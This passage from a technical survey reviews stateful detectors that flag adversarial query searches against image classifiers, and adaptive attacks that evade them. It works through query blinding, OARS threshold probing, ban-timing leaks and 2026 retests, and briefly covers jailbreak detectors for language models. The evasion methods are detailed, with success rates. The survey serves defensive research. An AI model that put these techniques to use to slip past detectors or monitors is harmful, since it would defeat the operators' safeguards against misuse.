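The paper's experiments are more informative. They tested the fingerprints of Blacklight and PIHA on a million images from ImageNet and a million from TinyImages, the much larger collection behind CIFAR-10, and added noise to 100 images to estimate how many attack queries each would detect. At every noise level, a threshold that detected more attack queries also flagged more ordinary ones, and stronger noise worsened this tradeoff. PIHA did better than Blacklight on TinyImages, but both did poorly on ImageNet once the noise level β exceeded 0.01,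 or one hundredth of the brightness range.

Noise hurts the attacker too. Gradients estimated from noisier queries pointed in worse directions, so a step along them raised the classifier's error by less. This finding rests on the measurements, because the accompanying theorem fails for very small β, where the gradient estimate shrinks toward zero.

### Rare attacks and frequent false alarms

Even a low false positive rate produces many false alarms when attacks are rare. *Blacklight* considers a model that receives millions or tens of millions of queries a day. As an illustration, suppose 10 million queries arrive in a day and 10,000 of them belong to one adversarial search. A detector with 98% coverage flags 9,800 of those. With a false positive rate of 0.1%, it also flags 9,990 of the other 9,990,000, so slightly more than half of the day's alarms are false.

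The share of alarms that are correct is called precision. If c is the coverage, f the false positive rate and p the share of queries that belong to attacks, then

precision = c·p / (c·p + f·(1 − p))

Most tests of stateful detectors ignore p. *Query Provenance Analysis* is an exception: it mixed attacks into benign traffic so that they made up 1% of queries. On ImageNet, Blacklight detected 95% of HopSkipJump's queries with a false positive rate of 0.14% and a precision of 87%. If attacks made up 0.1% of queries, as in the illustration, the same detection and false positive rates would give a precision of 40%. Precision falls further when searches are shorter. If the day's only search were a block-flipping attack of 39 queries, fewer than 1 alarm in 250 would be real.

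An operator may care more about detecting a search than about each alarm. The 9,800 true alarms all concern variations on one picture, while false alarms caused by chance resemblance are spread across the whole service. Looking for clusters of alarms would therefore reveal the search, unless honest customers also produce clusters.

### Honest customers who repeat themselves

A fixed camera constantly produces such clusters. Lee and colleagues tested Blacklight on camera footage and three other kinds of traffic. For each kind, they prepared 100 sequences of 50 queries and counted how many the detector flagged. They also tested their own two-step detector and a version of Blacklight with settings tuned for accuracy on their data. Each cell gives the count for CIFAR-10, then for ImageNet.

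| Sequences of 50 queries | Blacklight, default | Blacklight, tuned | Two-step detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five kinds of attack | 100 / 100 | 53 / 41 | 100 / 100 |
| Randomly chosen images | 0 / 18 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| One image with random noise added | 97 / 76 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| Successive camera frames | 100 / 96 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |

With its default settings, Blacklight could not distinguish a camera's queries from an attacker's. Tuning removed the false alarms but also about half the detections. The two-step detector first collects similar queries, then uses the Ljung–Box statistical test to check for the correlation over time that a search leaves in the classifier's scores.

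The separation is perfect here, but the test depends on the scores for innocent frames varying without a pattern. A camera filming a scene as daylight fades might well produce scores that drift. The second step also needs at least 15 similar queries, and in a mixed stream the detector took about 20 queries on average to identify an attack on CIFAR-10 and 45 on ImageNet. The block-flipping attack, which was not among the five, would often have finished by then.

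Retries are easier to deal with. A program that gets no reply within a few seconds will usually send the same image again, and the service can return its earlier answer. An attacker learns nothing from that if the classifier always gives the same answer to the same input. Near-copies are harder to handle. A shop may photograph every product on the same white table, and an insurer may scan thousands of copies of one form. In the mixed stream, the two-step detector raised some false alarms on ImageNet because pictures had similar backgrounds. The same problem occurs with text, where a company's software may send requests that are identical except for a name or an order number.

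Popular content is the most awkward case. When a picture spreads through a social network, thousands of people may submit it to the same moderation service, each copy compressed or cropped slightly differently. A detector with a separate history for each account would record one copy per person and raise no alarm. Blacklight keeps one store for all accounts, so it could flag nearly all the later copies. But the shared store also prevents an attacker from hiding a search by spreading it over many accounts, and the service can't tell from the similarity of the pictures alone whether they come from many people or from one person with many accounts. A shared store can also be abused, because anyone who knows which picture another customer is about to submit can get it refused by sending it first.

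### Benchmarks as a substitute for real traffic

Most published false positive rates, including those for Blacklight and for the detector of Chen and colleagues, come from benchmark collections in which each image appears once and the images were chosen for variety. In one analysis in *Query Provenance Analysis*, 84% of benign queries had no detectable link to any earlier query. But the paper also notes that honest customers may photograph one object from several angles or in changing light.

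*Mind the Gap* (Park, McLaughlin and Alouani, 2025) measures false positives on more demanding data. Besides the usual benchmarks, it uses film frames, road scenes recorded for driver-assistance systems, and aerial surveillance footage, three collections that differ in how similar their images are to one another. Its detector compares the changes between successive queries instead of the queries themselves.

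Research on jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a language model to produce forbidden content, shows that a threshold set on curated data can raise far more false alarms on prompts from real users. *Beyond AUROC* (Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues, 2026) tested four detectors that read signals inside the language model and one that looks for unusual text. All five judge each prompt alone, so the results apply to setting thresholds but not to tracking query history. Each threshold was set to flag 5% of a sample of 200 prompts from a curated collection. On prompts from real users, one of the detectors, MTK, then flagged between 11.6% and 27.2%, depending on the language model. The small sample did not explain the gap, because thresholds set on equally small samples of real prompts gave fewer false alarms.

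Setting the threshold on real prompts brought the false positive rate back to about 5%, but on the language model Llama-2, MTK's average detection rate over twelve families of jailbreak fell from 97% to 57%. For one family, a slight change in the threshold raised detection from 11% of prompts to all of them, while the false positive rate rose from 5.4% to 7.6%. With a false positive target of 1%, none of the four detectors that read internal signals had an average detection rate above 41.6%. A stateful detector may not lose as much accuracy, but its threshold can be wrong for the same reason. If a service's customers send pictures more alike than those in CIFAR-10, a threshold set on CIFAR-10 will flag more of them than intended.

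### What a false alarm costs

The number of false alarms a service can tolerate depends on how it responds to them. Blacklight refuses the queries it flags, which does little harm to honest customers when false alarms are random. But a fixed camera sends nearly identical frames, so it would get an answer to the first and then few or none until the scene changed or the service cleared its store of past queries, which Blacklight's designers suggest doing about once a day. Refusal also creates a problem for a platform that sends every post to a moderation endpoint. If the platform publishes posts that the endpoint refuses to judge, an attacker can get a post published by provoking a refusal. If it holds them back, the first person to post a popular picture may succeed while hardly anyone else can.

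Throttling, or slowing an account down, spreads the burden differently. Suppose a collision limits an account to one query a minute. A search of 10,000 queries would then take about a week, and one of 39 queries would take 39 minutes. A camera that sends a frame every second would lose 59 of every 60 frames, while a person who checks an occasional picture might not notice the limit.

Banning is the harshest response because one mistake ends the customer's access. Suppose a service closes accounts at the first collision and 0.1% of ordinary queries collide at random. A customer who sends ten queries a day then has a 26% chance of losing the account within 30 days. An honest customer may lose stored work and a paid subscription, while an attacker loses an account opened for the attack. Keeping the customer's risk down to 0.1% a month would require a false positive rate of about 1 in 300,000.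 The 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10 are far too few to confirm such a rate. A detector that wrongly flagged 1 query in 10,000, thirty times too many, would still produce no false alarms in a test of that size about 37% of the time.

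## What a detector's response reveals to an adaptive attacker

Most of the attacks described so far did not account for a detector. An adaptive attack, which the attacker designs or tunes with the defense in mind, is a harder test of the second premise of stateful defense, that the queries in a search resemble one another. An attacker who knows about the query store can disguise each query. They can also note which queries the service refuses and infer how far apart two queries must be to pass as unrelated.

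### Disguised queries

Chen and colleagues tried disguises on their own 2019 detector. They called the method query blinding, after a cryptographic technique that lets someone sign a document without seeing its contents. A blinding function, b, turns the image x that interests the attacker into one or more substitutes, each at least a minimum distance from x. The attacker sends only the substitutes. A revealing function, r, then uses the answers to estimate what the classifier would have returned for x:

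f(x) ≈ r(f(x′₀), f(x′₁), …, f(x′ₙ)), where b(x) = {x′₀, x′₁, …, x′ₙ}

In the simplest version, the attacker sends one altered copy of x and takes its label as the label of x. They might brighten the image by a random amount, turn it a few degrees or shift it sideways, assuming the classifier will still give it the same label.

That assumption is least reliable near the decision boundary, where the search takes place. In the two-pixel example, the boundary search ended at (57, 30), which totals 201 and passes. If the attacker brightens both pixels by 20 before sending it, the result is (77, 50). This is far from every earlier query, but it totals 281, so the service blocks it and the attacker wrongly concludes that (57, 30) fails. Brightening by only 1 gives (58, 31), which totals exactly 205 and gets the right verdict, but it is only 2.2 away from the earlier query (60, 30), so a detector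 with a threshold of 5 catches it.

Chen and colleagues tried to hide the queries of a label-only gradient-estimation attack from a detector by applying eight kinds of change to them, including noise, rotation, cropping and changes of brightness. Without these changes, the attack always succeeded. With mild changes, its success rate ranged from 0% for one kind of random noise to 55% for brightness, and none of the changes hid the queries. The brightness attack took 13,500 queries on average and triggered 264 detections, the most that the detector's design permits for that many queries. Stronger brightness changes lowered the success rate to 43% and still did not hide the queries. The test favored the defender because the detector's similarity encoder had been trained on the same eight kinds of change.

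An attacker can make the answers more reliable by sending more disguised copies and pooling the results. For an attack that rescaled pixel values, raising the number of copies per estimated score from 2 to 50 increased the success rate from 27% to 83% and the number of detections from 246 to 6,614.

The best disguise came from an auto-encoder, a neural network that normally learns to reproduce its input. Chen and colleagues trained one to produce copies whose pixels differed greatly from one another but which kept the original label. To avoid giving the attacker an unfair advantage, they trained it against a substitute classifier built from a tenth of the CIFAR-10 training images. The gradient attack then succeeded 76% of the time, with 13,400 queries and 97 detections on average. That many queries could have triggered about 262 detections, so the disguise prevented nearly two thirds of them.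 An attacker who lost an account at each detection would still need about 97 accounts to make one adversarial image. Chen and colleagues suggest that the auto-encoder could do better if it were trained against an imitation of the similarity encoder instead of pixel distance.

Disguises disrupted the boundary walk more. The walk sets the length of its next step from the results of recent ones. Brightness changes introduced errors that made it shorten its steps until it stalled, and its success rate fell from 100% to 2%. With the auto-encoder, it succeeded 61% of the time and triggered 240 detections.

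Score feedback allows a better revealing function. Over short distances, a neural network's scores change almost in a straight line, so an attacker can calculate the score of one image from two others that lie further along the same direction. Let d be the distance from x to the first substitute, s the gap between the two substitutes, and y₀ and y₁ their scores. Then

f(x) ≈ y₀ + (d/s) · (y₀ − y₁)

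An attacker who wants the score of (61, 40) in the two-pixel example can send (81, 40) and (91, 40), which score 283 and 313. The formula gives 283 + 2 × (283 − 313) = 223, the correct score. The estimate is exact because the toy classifier's score changes linearly. On a real network the estimate is approximate, and the effect of errors in the two scores grows with d/s. Chen and colleagues found that a score-based gradient attack could still use this method to defeat their detector, and concluded that their defense did not extend to services that return scores.

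Feng and colleagues tested six attacks against Blacklight, disguising their queries with small random rotations, shifts and zooms. On CIFAR-10, five of the six succeeded on at most 1% of images. Square Attack succeeded on 33%, but those successes took only two queries on average, so there was usually little search to hide.

### How refusals reveal the threshold

Attackers who disguise their queries fail when they have to guess how much to change each one. Feng and colleagues removed the guesswork with a method called Oracle-guided Adaptive Rejection Sampling (OARS), which uses the detector itself as an oracle, meaning a reliable source of answers to an attacker's questions. The attacker learns from a refusal that a query lies within the similarity threshold of an earlier one, and from an answer that it does not. After some of each, the attacker knows roughly where the threshold is and can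 space queries just beyond it.

Suppose the two-pixel service returns scores and refuses any query less than 5 away from an earlier one. The attacker sends (60, 40), which scores 220. The service refuses the next query, (63, 40), so the attacker learns that the threshold is above 3. It answers (60, 46) with a score of 226, so the threshold is at most 6. The attacker now keeps each new query at least 6 away from all earlier ones. Darkening the first pixel by 6 gives (54, 40), which scores 202 and passes. The search took four queries, one of them refused. The same detector would have refused every probe in the original gradient search, starting with the first, (61, 40).

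On a real classifier, wide spacing makes the search less efficient, because answers from distant images give a poorer estimate of the gradient at the current one. OARS therefore aims for the smallest spacing that usually gets an answer. It sets the noise used in gradient estimation, the length of each step, and the gap between two images during binary search for the boundary this way. If the service still refuses a query, the attacker replaces it with another random one. The attacker does not need to know which detector the service uses, or whether it uses one.

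### Results against existing detectors

Feng and colleagues added OARS to six attacks: NES (the gradient estimation attack of Ilyas and colleagues), Square Attack, HopSkipJump, QEBA, SurFree and the Boundary Attack. They tested these against Blacklight and PIHA on CIFAR-10, ImageNet and CelebA-HQ, where the classifier had to identify celebrities from portraits. They tested them against IIoT-SDA on a collection of malware for industrial equipment. The fourth defense, the 2019 detector, bans accounts and keeps a separate history for each, so they found it simpler to run the ordinary attacks against it over several accounts. Each test covered 100 inputs with a limit of 100,000 queries, and the detector stayed active while the attacker measured its threshold.

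The table shows the results against Blacklight. All six unmodified attacks had a success rate of 0%. The numbers in parentheses are the average queries per success, including queries used to find the threshold.

| Attack | Feedback and goal | CIFAR-10, blinding | CIFAR-10, OARS | ImageNet, OARS | CelebA-HQ, OARS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NES | scores, targeted | 0% | 99% (1,540) | 100% (10,551) | 100% (7,719) |
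| Square Attack | scores, untargeted | 33% | 93% (218) | 84% (173) | 96% (211) |
| HopSkipJump | labels, targeted | 0% | 82% (1,615) | 50% (27,620) | 77% (31,512) |
| QEBA | labels, targeted | 0% | 98% (1,294) | 50% (37,924) | 93% (8,931) |
| SurFree | labels, untargeted | 1% | 81% (145) | 93% (1,006) | 98% (167) |
| Boundary Attack | labels, untargeted | 0% | 98% (3,302) | 38% (4,262) | 73% (1,974) |

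A repeat with 1,000 CIFAR-10 images gave success rates of 83% to 99%. PIHA did no better overall. OARS attacks succeeded against it on 67% to 99% of CIFAR-10 images and 46% to 100% of ImageNet images. On the malware collection, five of the six attacks succeeded at least 97% of the time, but IIoT-SDA was already weak, since unmodified SurFree had beaten it on 91% of the samples.

Blacklight was most effective on ImageNet, where HopSkipJump, QEBA and the Boundary Attack succeeded on 38% to 50% of images. The same three attacks succeeded on 73% to 93% of the portraits in CelebA-HQ. Feng and colleagues suggest that attacks need more queries as the number of categories and the image size increase, and ImageNet has 1,000 categories to the 307 people in CelebA-HQ. Image size alone does not explain the difference, because the CelebA-HQ portraits are slightly larger.

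Replacing refused queries was enough for some attacks, even without adjusting the spacing. SurFree succeeded this way against Blacklight on 79% of CIFAR-10 images and 71% of ImageNet images. It looks for promising directions at random, so when the service refuses one, it can try another. NES, HopSkipJump and QEBA remained at 0% because they estimate gradients from many images close together, and replacement samples from the same small neighborhood also collide.

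A second test of OARS only partly matched the earlier results. Lee and colleagues used it with HopSkipJump and the Boundary Attack against Blacklight, on 20 images from each of two collections and with a limit of 50,000 queries. On ImageNet the two attacks succeeded on 35% and 55% of images, not far from the 50% and 38% in the table. On CIFAR-10 neither succeeded once, compared with 82% and 98% earlier, and that difference is too large to be due to chance even with 20 images. The two teams probably configured the attacks differently. Lee and colleagues report that HopSkipJump normally needs 20,000 to 24,000 queries with no defense, while the version in the table beat the detector on CIFAR-10 with about 1,600. These uneven results suggest that OARS needs careful tuning. Feng and colleagues say tuning takes about 1,000 queries for each new image collection, mostly to choose the range of spacings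 to try.

Feng and colleagues estimated the attacker's extra cost from the prices of commercial classifiers, which charge about $1 to $1.50 per 1,000 queries. On CIFAR-10, NES needs about 900 queries with no detector and 1,540 with Blacklight, which adds less than a dollar. The largest increase, about $18, was for HopSkipJump on ImageNet. Both figures exclude failed searches. HopSkipJump failed on half of the ImageNet images, and if every failure used all 100,000 queries, each success would cost a further $100 to $150. An attacker who will accept any wrong label could instead use SurFree, which succeeded on 93% of the same images with about 1,000 queries per image.

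### Stricter settings

The simplest response to OARS is a stricter threshold. Feng and colleagues raised Blacklight's distance threshold from 0.5 to 0.7, so that about 15 matching hashes out of 50 were enough to flag a query, instead of more than 25. The false positive rate, measured on about a million ordinary images, rose from 0.2% to 0.9%. At those rates, a service with 10 million ordinary queries a day would reject about 90,000 of them instead of 20,000. Every attack still succeeded more than 63% of the time, because OARS found the new threshold and spaced the queries further apart.

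Other changes to the detector achieved little more. Feng and colleagues tried four other combinations of window length and bucket width, resetting the threshold each time to keep the false positive rate at 0.2%, and every attack still succeeded at least 80% of the time. When they replaced Blacklight's fingerprint with a standard perceptual hash, NES succeeded 99% of the time against PHash and 96% against Facebook's PDQ. Running Blacklight and PIHA together on CIFAR-10 left success rates between 63% and 95%, only 1 to 9 percentage points lower than with PIHA alone, depending on the attack. To an attacker, two detectors that can each refuse a query behave like one stricter detector, while honest customers face the false alarms of both.

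These failures contradict the argument in the 2020 draft of *Blacklight* that an attacker cannot keep queries apart while staying within the perturbation budget, and they support the earlier calculation that two images within the budget can share almost none of their hashes. Real attacks cannot choose every query freely, because they need useful answers, but they do not have to send near-duplicates.

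Lee and colleagues found a way past Blacklight that takes much less probing than OARS. They moved one randomly chosen value in each window into another bucket, which changed the hashes but left the image almost the same, and combined this with the Boundary Attack. They showed an adversarial image made this way but gave no success rate. They argue that the attack works because a fast hash only approximates the similarity the defender cares about, so attackers can look for similar images with different hashes. Their own detector rounds pixel values at random, in a way the attacker cannot see, and it held both OARS attacks to a 0% success rate. Other detectors designed since OARS, such as the one in *Query Provenance Analysis*, examine the whole sequence of queries instead of comparing them one by one.

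### What refusals and bans give away

OARS works because the attacker can tell when a query has collided with an earlier one. Refusing single queries is the mildest response for honest customers, but it lets the attacker test the detector's threshold with every query for no more than the query fee. Banning the account reveals the same information, but the attacker loses an account with each detection.

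Chen and colleagues estimated how much information a ban reveals to an attacker. By their calculation, the attacker learns most per query by sending the 50 queries that the detector needs before it can react, then sending queries that each have about a 1 in 18 chance of triggering a ban. The ban comes after about 18 more queries on average, or 68 in all, and its timing reveals about 5.6 bits, enough to pick out one of 48 equally likely possibilities.

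They judged that an attacker trying to copy or fool the secret similarity encoder would still need thousands of accounts, since such attacks usually take tens or hundreds of thousands of examples. But an attacker using the principle behind OARS needs far less information, because they only have to find one distance, the detection threshold. Locating it to within a thousandth of its possible range takes ten halvings, or 10 bits, which two accounts could supply in theory. A real search would need more, because whether two queries collide depends on the direction of the change as well as its size.

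The defender can hide which query caused a ban by delaying it. Suppose the service waits to ban an account until its total number of queries reaches the next power of two, and no account sends more than 2²⁰ queries, about a million. A ban can then come at only 21 different moments, so it reveals at most log₂ 21, or about 4.4 bits. This is a larger improvement than a comparison with 5.6 bits suggests. The most efficient strategy yields 5.6 bits, but with immediate bans, an attacker patient enough to spread the possible moments evenly over a million queries could learn up to 20 bits from one account.

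However, the attacker keeps receiving answers during the delay. An account detected at its 65th query would stay open until its 128th, and Chen and colleagues note that a direct attack might then need only half as many accounts. They also propose a finer schedule that allows bans only when the number of queries reaches 50 × 1.1ⁱ for a whole number i. This gives the attacker at most 10% more answers and reveals at most 6.7 bits per account. The auto-encoder attack would then need about 88 accounts instead of 97. Both schedules protect the encoder, but they don't stop an attack that finishes before the first possible ban.

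Refusals can also reveal what other customers have sent. Feng and colleagues describe a test for whether a service keeps one query store for all accounts. The attacker sends an image from one account until the service refuses it, then sends it from a second account. If the service refuses it there too, the accounts share a history. *Privacy Side Channels in Machine Learning Systems* (2023) showed that a similar test can expose other people's uploads. An attacker who suspects that someone has uploaded a particular picture uploads it too, and a refusal confirms the suspicion. In a simulation with Blacklight, the test correctly separated 1,000 CIFAR-10 images that customers had sent from 1,000 that they had not. It works only once per picture until the store clears, because the store then contains the attacker's own copy, but once may be enough. Keeping a separate history for each account would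 prevent this leak but would let an attacker hide a search by switching accounts.

### Misleading answers

If refusals inform the attacker, the service could instead answer every query and return false labels for those that collide. Feng and colleagues see two problems with random labels. An attacker can study the distribution of answers and work out which ones are random. Random labels may also give an attacker errors directly, because sending the same picture twice may return a wrong label for the second copy. With ten categories, a label chosen uniformly at random is wrong nine times out of ten, so the attacker would usually have a misclassified image without changing any pixels.

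If a moderation filter with only two verdicts answered collisions at random, it would let a forbidden image through half the time. Returning "blocked" for every collision would prevent this, but an attacker could still detect a collision by sending an obviously harmless picture twice and seeing the second copy blocked. The same rule would also block people who share a popular picture. Repeating the stored image's label avoids errors on exact copies, but if the stored image was adversarial, later customers can receive its wrong label.

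Other defenses distort scores without using query history. In *Random Noise Defense Against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, Qin, Fan and colleagues (2021) add random noise to each query before classifying it. Their analysis shows that the protection depends on how large this noise is relative to the attacker's. Noise large enough to hinder the search also makes the classifier less accurate, and an attacker can average some of it out by repeating queries. *Adversarial Attack on Attackers* (2022) proposes small, systematic changes to the scores that misdirect a search while preserving the label.

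Attackers can also adapt to defenses that change scores systematically. *Dashed Line Defense* (Fu, Guo and Luo, 2026) tested one such defense against an attacker who reverses direction whenever the search stops making progress. On one ImageNet classifier, the reversals cut accuracy under attack from 61.7% to 41.5% for the stronger version of the defense, and from 79.9% to 17.5% for a simpler version. The paper's proposed replacement makes the scores jump between two patterns. None of the four tactics tried against it brought accuracy below 66% on the same classifier, but one brought it down to about 61% on another classifier.

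*Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (Javeri, Hezareh and colleagues, 2026) alters the scores so that the estimated gradient points away from the true one. The better of two adaptive attacks succeeded on 30.1% of images against this defense, compared with 40.5% against *Adversarial Attack on Attackers* and 36.2% against a defense that rescales scores at random. But ordinary Square Attack did slightly better against the new defense, succeeding on 33.8% of images, so the adaptations may have been poorly suited to the defense. Random input noise can also change the label, but the other methods alter only the scores, so they don't protect against an attacker who uses only labels.

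## Detectors that judge the whole sequence of queries

OARS gets past Blacklight and PIHA because the attacker needs to control only one quantity, the distance from each new query to its nearest neighbor in the store. Later designers therefore looked for evidence in the whole sequence of queries. In the two-pixel example, the attacker and an honest customer each sent a pair of images 3 apart, so no threshold on the distance between two images could separate them. But the attacker sent seven images, most of them close to one another, while the customer sent only two.

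### Linking queries into a graph

*Query Provenance Analysis* builds a detector, QPA, on this difference. The name comes from computer security, where analysts trace an intrusion by mapping how the programs and files on a system affected one another. QPA makes a similar map of queries. It links each new query to the most similar stored query if the two images share enough of their PIHA hash values. To set the minimum share for a link, the operator loads about 1,000 ordinary images and takes the 90th percentile of their similarities to one another.

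An ordinary image usually ends up alone or in a small group. A search grows into a tree, because the attacker tries many small variations on one image, moves to a better image, and then tries variations on that one. QPA gives each group G of linked queries an anomaly score, the sum of the similarities along its links:

PAS(G) = Σ sim(xᵢ, xⱼ), over all linked pairs in G

In the two-pixel example, suppose the similarity of two images is 20 minus their distance. The detector links each new image to the closest earlier one if their similarity is above zero, choosing the more recent image in a tie. The boundary search then forms a tree of four links with similarities 10, 14, 14 and 17, which add up to a score of 55. The customer's pair has one link and a score of 17.

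The detector sums the similarities instead of averaging them because the OARS attack lowers the similarity of each query. An attacker who halves every similarity but needs twice as many queries has the same total.

QPA then applies Grubbs's test, a standard outlier check that measures how many standard deviations the highest score lies above the average. If the gap is larger than chance would explain, QPA marks that group, sets it aside and tests the next highest. A small neural network then examines the shape of each marked group of more than 15 queries to clear ordinary images that happen to have clustered. In tests with HopSkipJump, removing the network raised the false positive rate from about zero to 5.3%. Removing the minimum similarity for links cut precision to 29%. The network's training data included sequences from each type of attack, so the tests do not show how it would treat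 an unfamiliar kind of search.

### How QPA performed

The designers ran six attacks on handwritten digits, CIFAR-10, ImageNet and the CelebA-HQ portraits. To measure detection, they mixed the attacks into ordinary traffic, with attack queries making up 1% of the total. The last row of the table comes from a separate test on video frames of people's faces. The PIHA figures leave out the digits because PIHA needs color images.

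| Average result | Blacklight | PIHA | QPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 71% | 77% | 96% |
| Precision | 77% | 81% | 98% |
| False positive rate | 0.77% | 0.17% | 0.04% |
| Queries to first detection | 5 | 5 | 20 |
| Attack success with query blinding | 7.8% | 7.7% | 0.3% |
| Attack success with OARS | 77.6% | 87.7% | 4.1% |
| False positive rate on video frames | 31.7% | 23.7% | 0.2% |

A trace of one OARS attack on ImageNet supports the designers' explanation of these results. About 97% of its queries got past Blacklight, and it succeeded after 3,075 queries, but against QPA it failed after 614 attempts. The similarity between individual queries never crossed the threshold a pairwise detector would use, but the group's score kept rising.

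QPA was weakest on CIFAR-10, where Square Attack with OARS succeeded on 20% of images and QEBA on 18%. Its designers explain that these attacks can finish within ten queries on some images, before the group of queries is large enough to judge. QPA therefore reacts later than Blacklight, but it raises fewer false alarms and resists OARS better.

QPA also ran 3 to 11 times faster than Blacklight on the same computer across the four datasets, taking 1.9 milliseconds per query on CIFAR-10 and 14.5 on ImageNet. It is faster because it keeps only the 20 highest-scoring groups in memory and moves the rest to disk. QPA also erases its whole history every 24 hours.

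The daily reset allows an attacker to send a few queries, stop at the first refusal and resume the next day. The designers calculate that this would take 333 days, dividing the 6,721 queries of an average attack by the 20 or so that QPA lets through before it reacts. But that average is inflated by attacks on handwritten digits that need many queries, in one case 49,570. Square Attack needs about 346 queries on ImageNet, where QPA reacts after about 18, so the same calculation gives 19 days. The block-flipping attack needs a median of 39 queries, which would take about two days. An attacker with many target pictures could also work on all of them each day.

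### The pattern of changes

Park and colleagues look at how the queries change from one to the next. Their detector, GWAD, takes three successive queries, computes the change from the first to the second and from the second to the third, and measures the angle between the two changes:

DS = cos ∠(δᵢ₋₁, δᵢ), where δᵢ = xᵢ − xᵢ₋₁

The value, called delta similarity, ranges from −1 for opposite changes to 1 for changes in the same direction. Gradient estimation produces characteristic values because random noise patterns in an image with thousands of pixels are almost exactly perpendicular to one another and almost equally long. Suppose an attacker sends three copies of an image with noise u₁, u₂ and u₃, each of length L. The image cancels out, so the changes between queries are u₂ − u₁ and u₃ − u₂. Each has length √2 · L, and their dot product is −L², so the delta similarity is −L²/(2L²) =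 −0.5. An attack that adds and then subtracts each noise pattern, as Ilyas and colleagues' method does, gives about −0.71 instead. Neither result depends on L, so using longer noise to space the queries further apart doesn't change them, which helps explain why GWAD remained effective against OARS.

Values from unrelated pictures also average about −0.5. On CIFAR-10, Park and colleagues measured a mean of −0.494 for ordinary queries, with a standard deviation of about 0.39, while values from an attack cluster at one or two points. A single value therefore can't distinguish an attack from ordinary queries, so GWAD collects the last 256 values in a histogram and passes it to a small neural network trained to recognize six attacks. Histograms of only 16 queries were enough to detect more than 99% of the activity of two attacks.

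GWAD detected at least 99.4% of the activity of each of the six attacks, and all the activity of two others absent from its training. Its false alarm rate was zero on road scenes and 1.3% on aerial footage, where Blacklight's was 16.9%. But its rate rose to 18% on successive film frames, compared with about 26% for Blacklight and PIHA. The OARS versions of gradient estimation, HopSkipJump and QEBA never succeeded against it, and the OARS version of Square Attack succeeded 5% of the time.

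The main weakness Park and colleagues found in GWAD was harmless queries mixed into the search. Its detection rate was unaffected by up to 1.5 harmless queries for each attack query, but fell to about 80% at two and close to zero at ten. On a service with a single shared history, other customers' queries would have the same effect without the attacker having to send them. Park and colleagues added a filter that discards any query unlike the previous 100, which restored detection to above 99% at ten harmless queries for each attack query. But a service that receives 10 million queries a day gets 100 queries in less than a second. A shared service would need a much longer memory or a separate history for each account, and separate histories are vulnerable to attackers who use many accounts.

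### The classifier's own answers

The two previous detectors examine the images, but the defender can also examine the classifier's probabilities, even when customers receive only labels. The boundary detector described earlier looks for near-ties between the top two categories. Lee and colleagues object that it may react too late, which applies to searches that start from the original image and push its score down. A boundary walk reaches the boundary early, while its image is still far outside the perturbation budget, and may then follow it for thousands of queries, giving the detector time to react. A more serious problem is that the detector counts near-ties per account, so an attacker can spread them over several accounts.

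Lee and colleagues look at the order of the probabilities. The Ljung–Box test in their two-step detector asks whether each value in a series helps predict later ones. For a series of n values the test computes

Q = n(n + 2) · Σ ρₖ² / (n − k)

where ρₖ is the correlation between values k places apart, and the sum runs over as many gaps k as the analyst chooses. Take only neighboring values, k = 1. If the probability of the original category falls steadily from 0.9 to 0.5 in four equal steps (0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.6, 0.5), then ρ₁ is 0.4 and Q is 1.4. In the order 0.8, 0.9, 0.6, 0.7, 0.5, ρ₁ is zero and so is Q. Chance alone would push Q above 5.0 in about 2.5% of random series, so five values cannot settle the matter. Fifteen steadily falling values give a Q of 11.7, which is clear evidence of a trend.

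The experimental results match this arithmetic. With 15 queries and a cutoff of 2.5%, the test flagged every Square Attack sequence and 2% of the ordinary ones. With a cutoff of 1%, it raised no false alarms but missed nearly half of the attacks. Lee and colleagues hid 50 attack queries at a time among thousands of ordinary images and camera frames. Of the queries the test flagged, 0% on CIFAR-10 and 6% on ImageNet were ordinary, compared with 31% and 42% for Blacklight at its default settings.

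The evidence that the detector works against adaptive attackers is weaker. The OARS test described earlier, in which the detector stopped every attack, covered only the first step, the search for similar queries. To evade that step, OARS had to add noise of up to about 14 brightness levels to HopSkipJump's CIFAR-10 queries, twice as much as it needed against Blacklight. But Blacklight also stopped both attacks on CIFAR-10, so only the ImageNet results show an improvement over it. Lee and colleagues did not test an attacker who tries to hide the trend in the probabilities.

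### The retests of 2026

In *On Evaluating Stateful Defence Models against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, Ali, Azad and colleagues (2026) retested QPA, GWAD and *AdvQDet* (2024). Earlier tests of AdvQDet had shown strong results against OARS. It compares queries in pairs. Its designers retrained part of CLIP, a widely used image model, to give nearly identical descriptions to an image and its adversarially altered copies. When a new query matches a stored image, the service repeats the answer it gave for that image.

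Ali and colleagues confirmed the reported resistance to OARS. Within 700 queries, an OARS version of Square Attack never succeeded against AdvQDet, even after four restarts with fresh random choices. Against QPA, it succeeded on 4% of images, and on 7% after restarts. Other attacks did far better. The table shows results for attacks that received the model's scores and could change each pixel value by at most 0.05. The tests used CIFAR-10 for GWAD and ImageNet for the other detectors.

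| Detector | Attack | Queries flagged, first run | Success, first run | Success after restarts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GWAD | ordinary Square Attack | 0.7% | over 99% | not tested |
| QPA | ordinary Square Attack | 98% | 32.5% | 41.5% (4 restarts) |
| QPA | tailored attack | 2.6% | 34.5% | 54.5% (4 restarts) |
| AdvQDet | tailored attack | 41% | 21% | 39% (9 restarts) |
| AdvQDet with random cropping | tailored attack | 56% | 11% | 21.5% (9 restarts) |

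GWAD failed against Square Attack, which made no attempt to evade it. Square Attack repaints patches of the image instead of adding random noise, so its queries need not produce the angles that GWAD had learned. Part of the failure came from a difference in how distortion was measured, since GWAD's designers had used the total change to the image. But when the attack's budget was reduced to 0.01, nearly 64% of the images were misclassified and also met the designers' limit.

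In the second row, QPA detected the search, but the attack still succeeded on about a third of the images. If QPA flags 98% of 700 queries, the attacker still gets about 13 answers, and Square Attack needs a median of only 11 queries against a standard ImageNet network. When distortion was measured by the total change, Square Attack succeeded against QPA on only 1% of images, which had hidden the problem.

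The tailored attack makes successive queries look like different pictures. It got about half of its queries past AdvQDet and nearly all of them past QPA. Restarts raised its success rate, because the attacker can start over once a detector clears its history. If each restart had to wait for QPA's daily reset, reaching the 54.5% success rate would take five days. Larger perturbation budgets also helped. At a budget of 0.09, total success reached 87.5% against QPA after 14 restarts and 75.5% against AdvQDet after 21.

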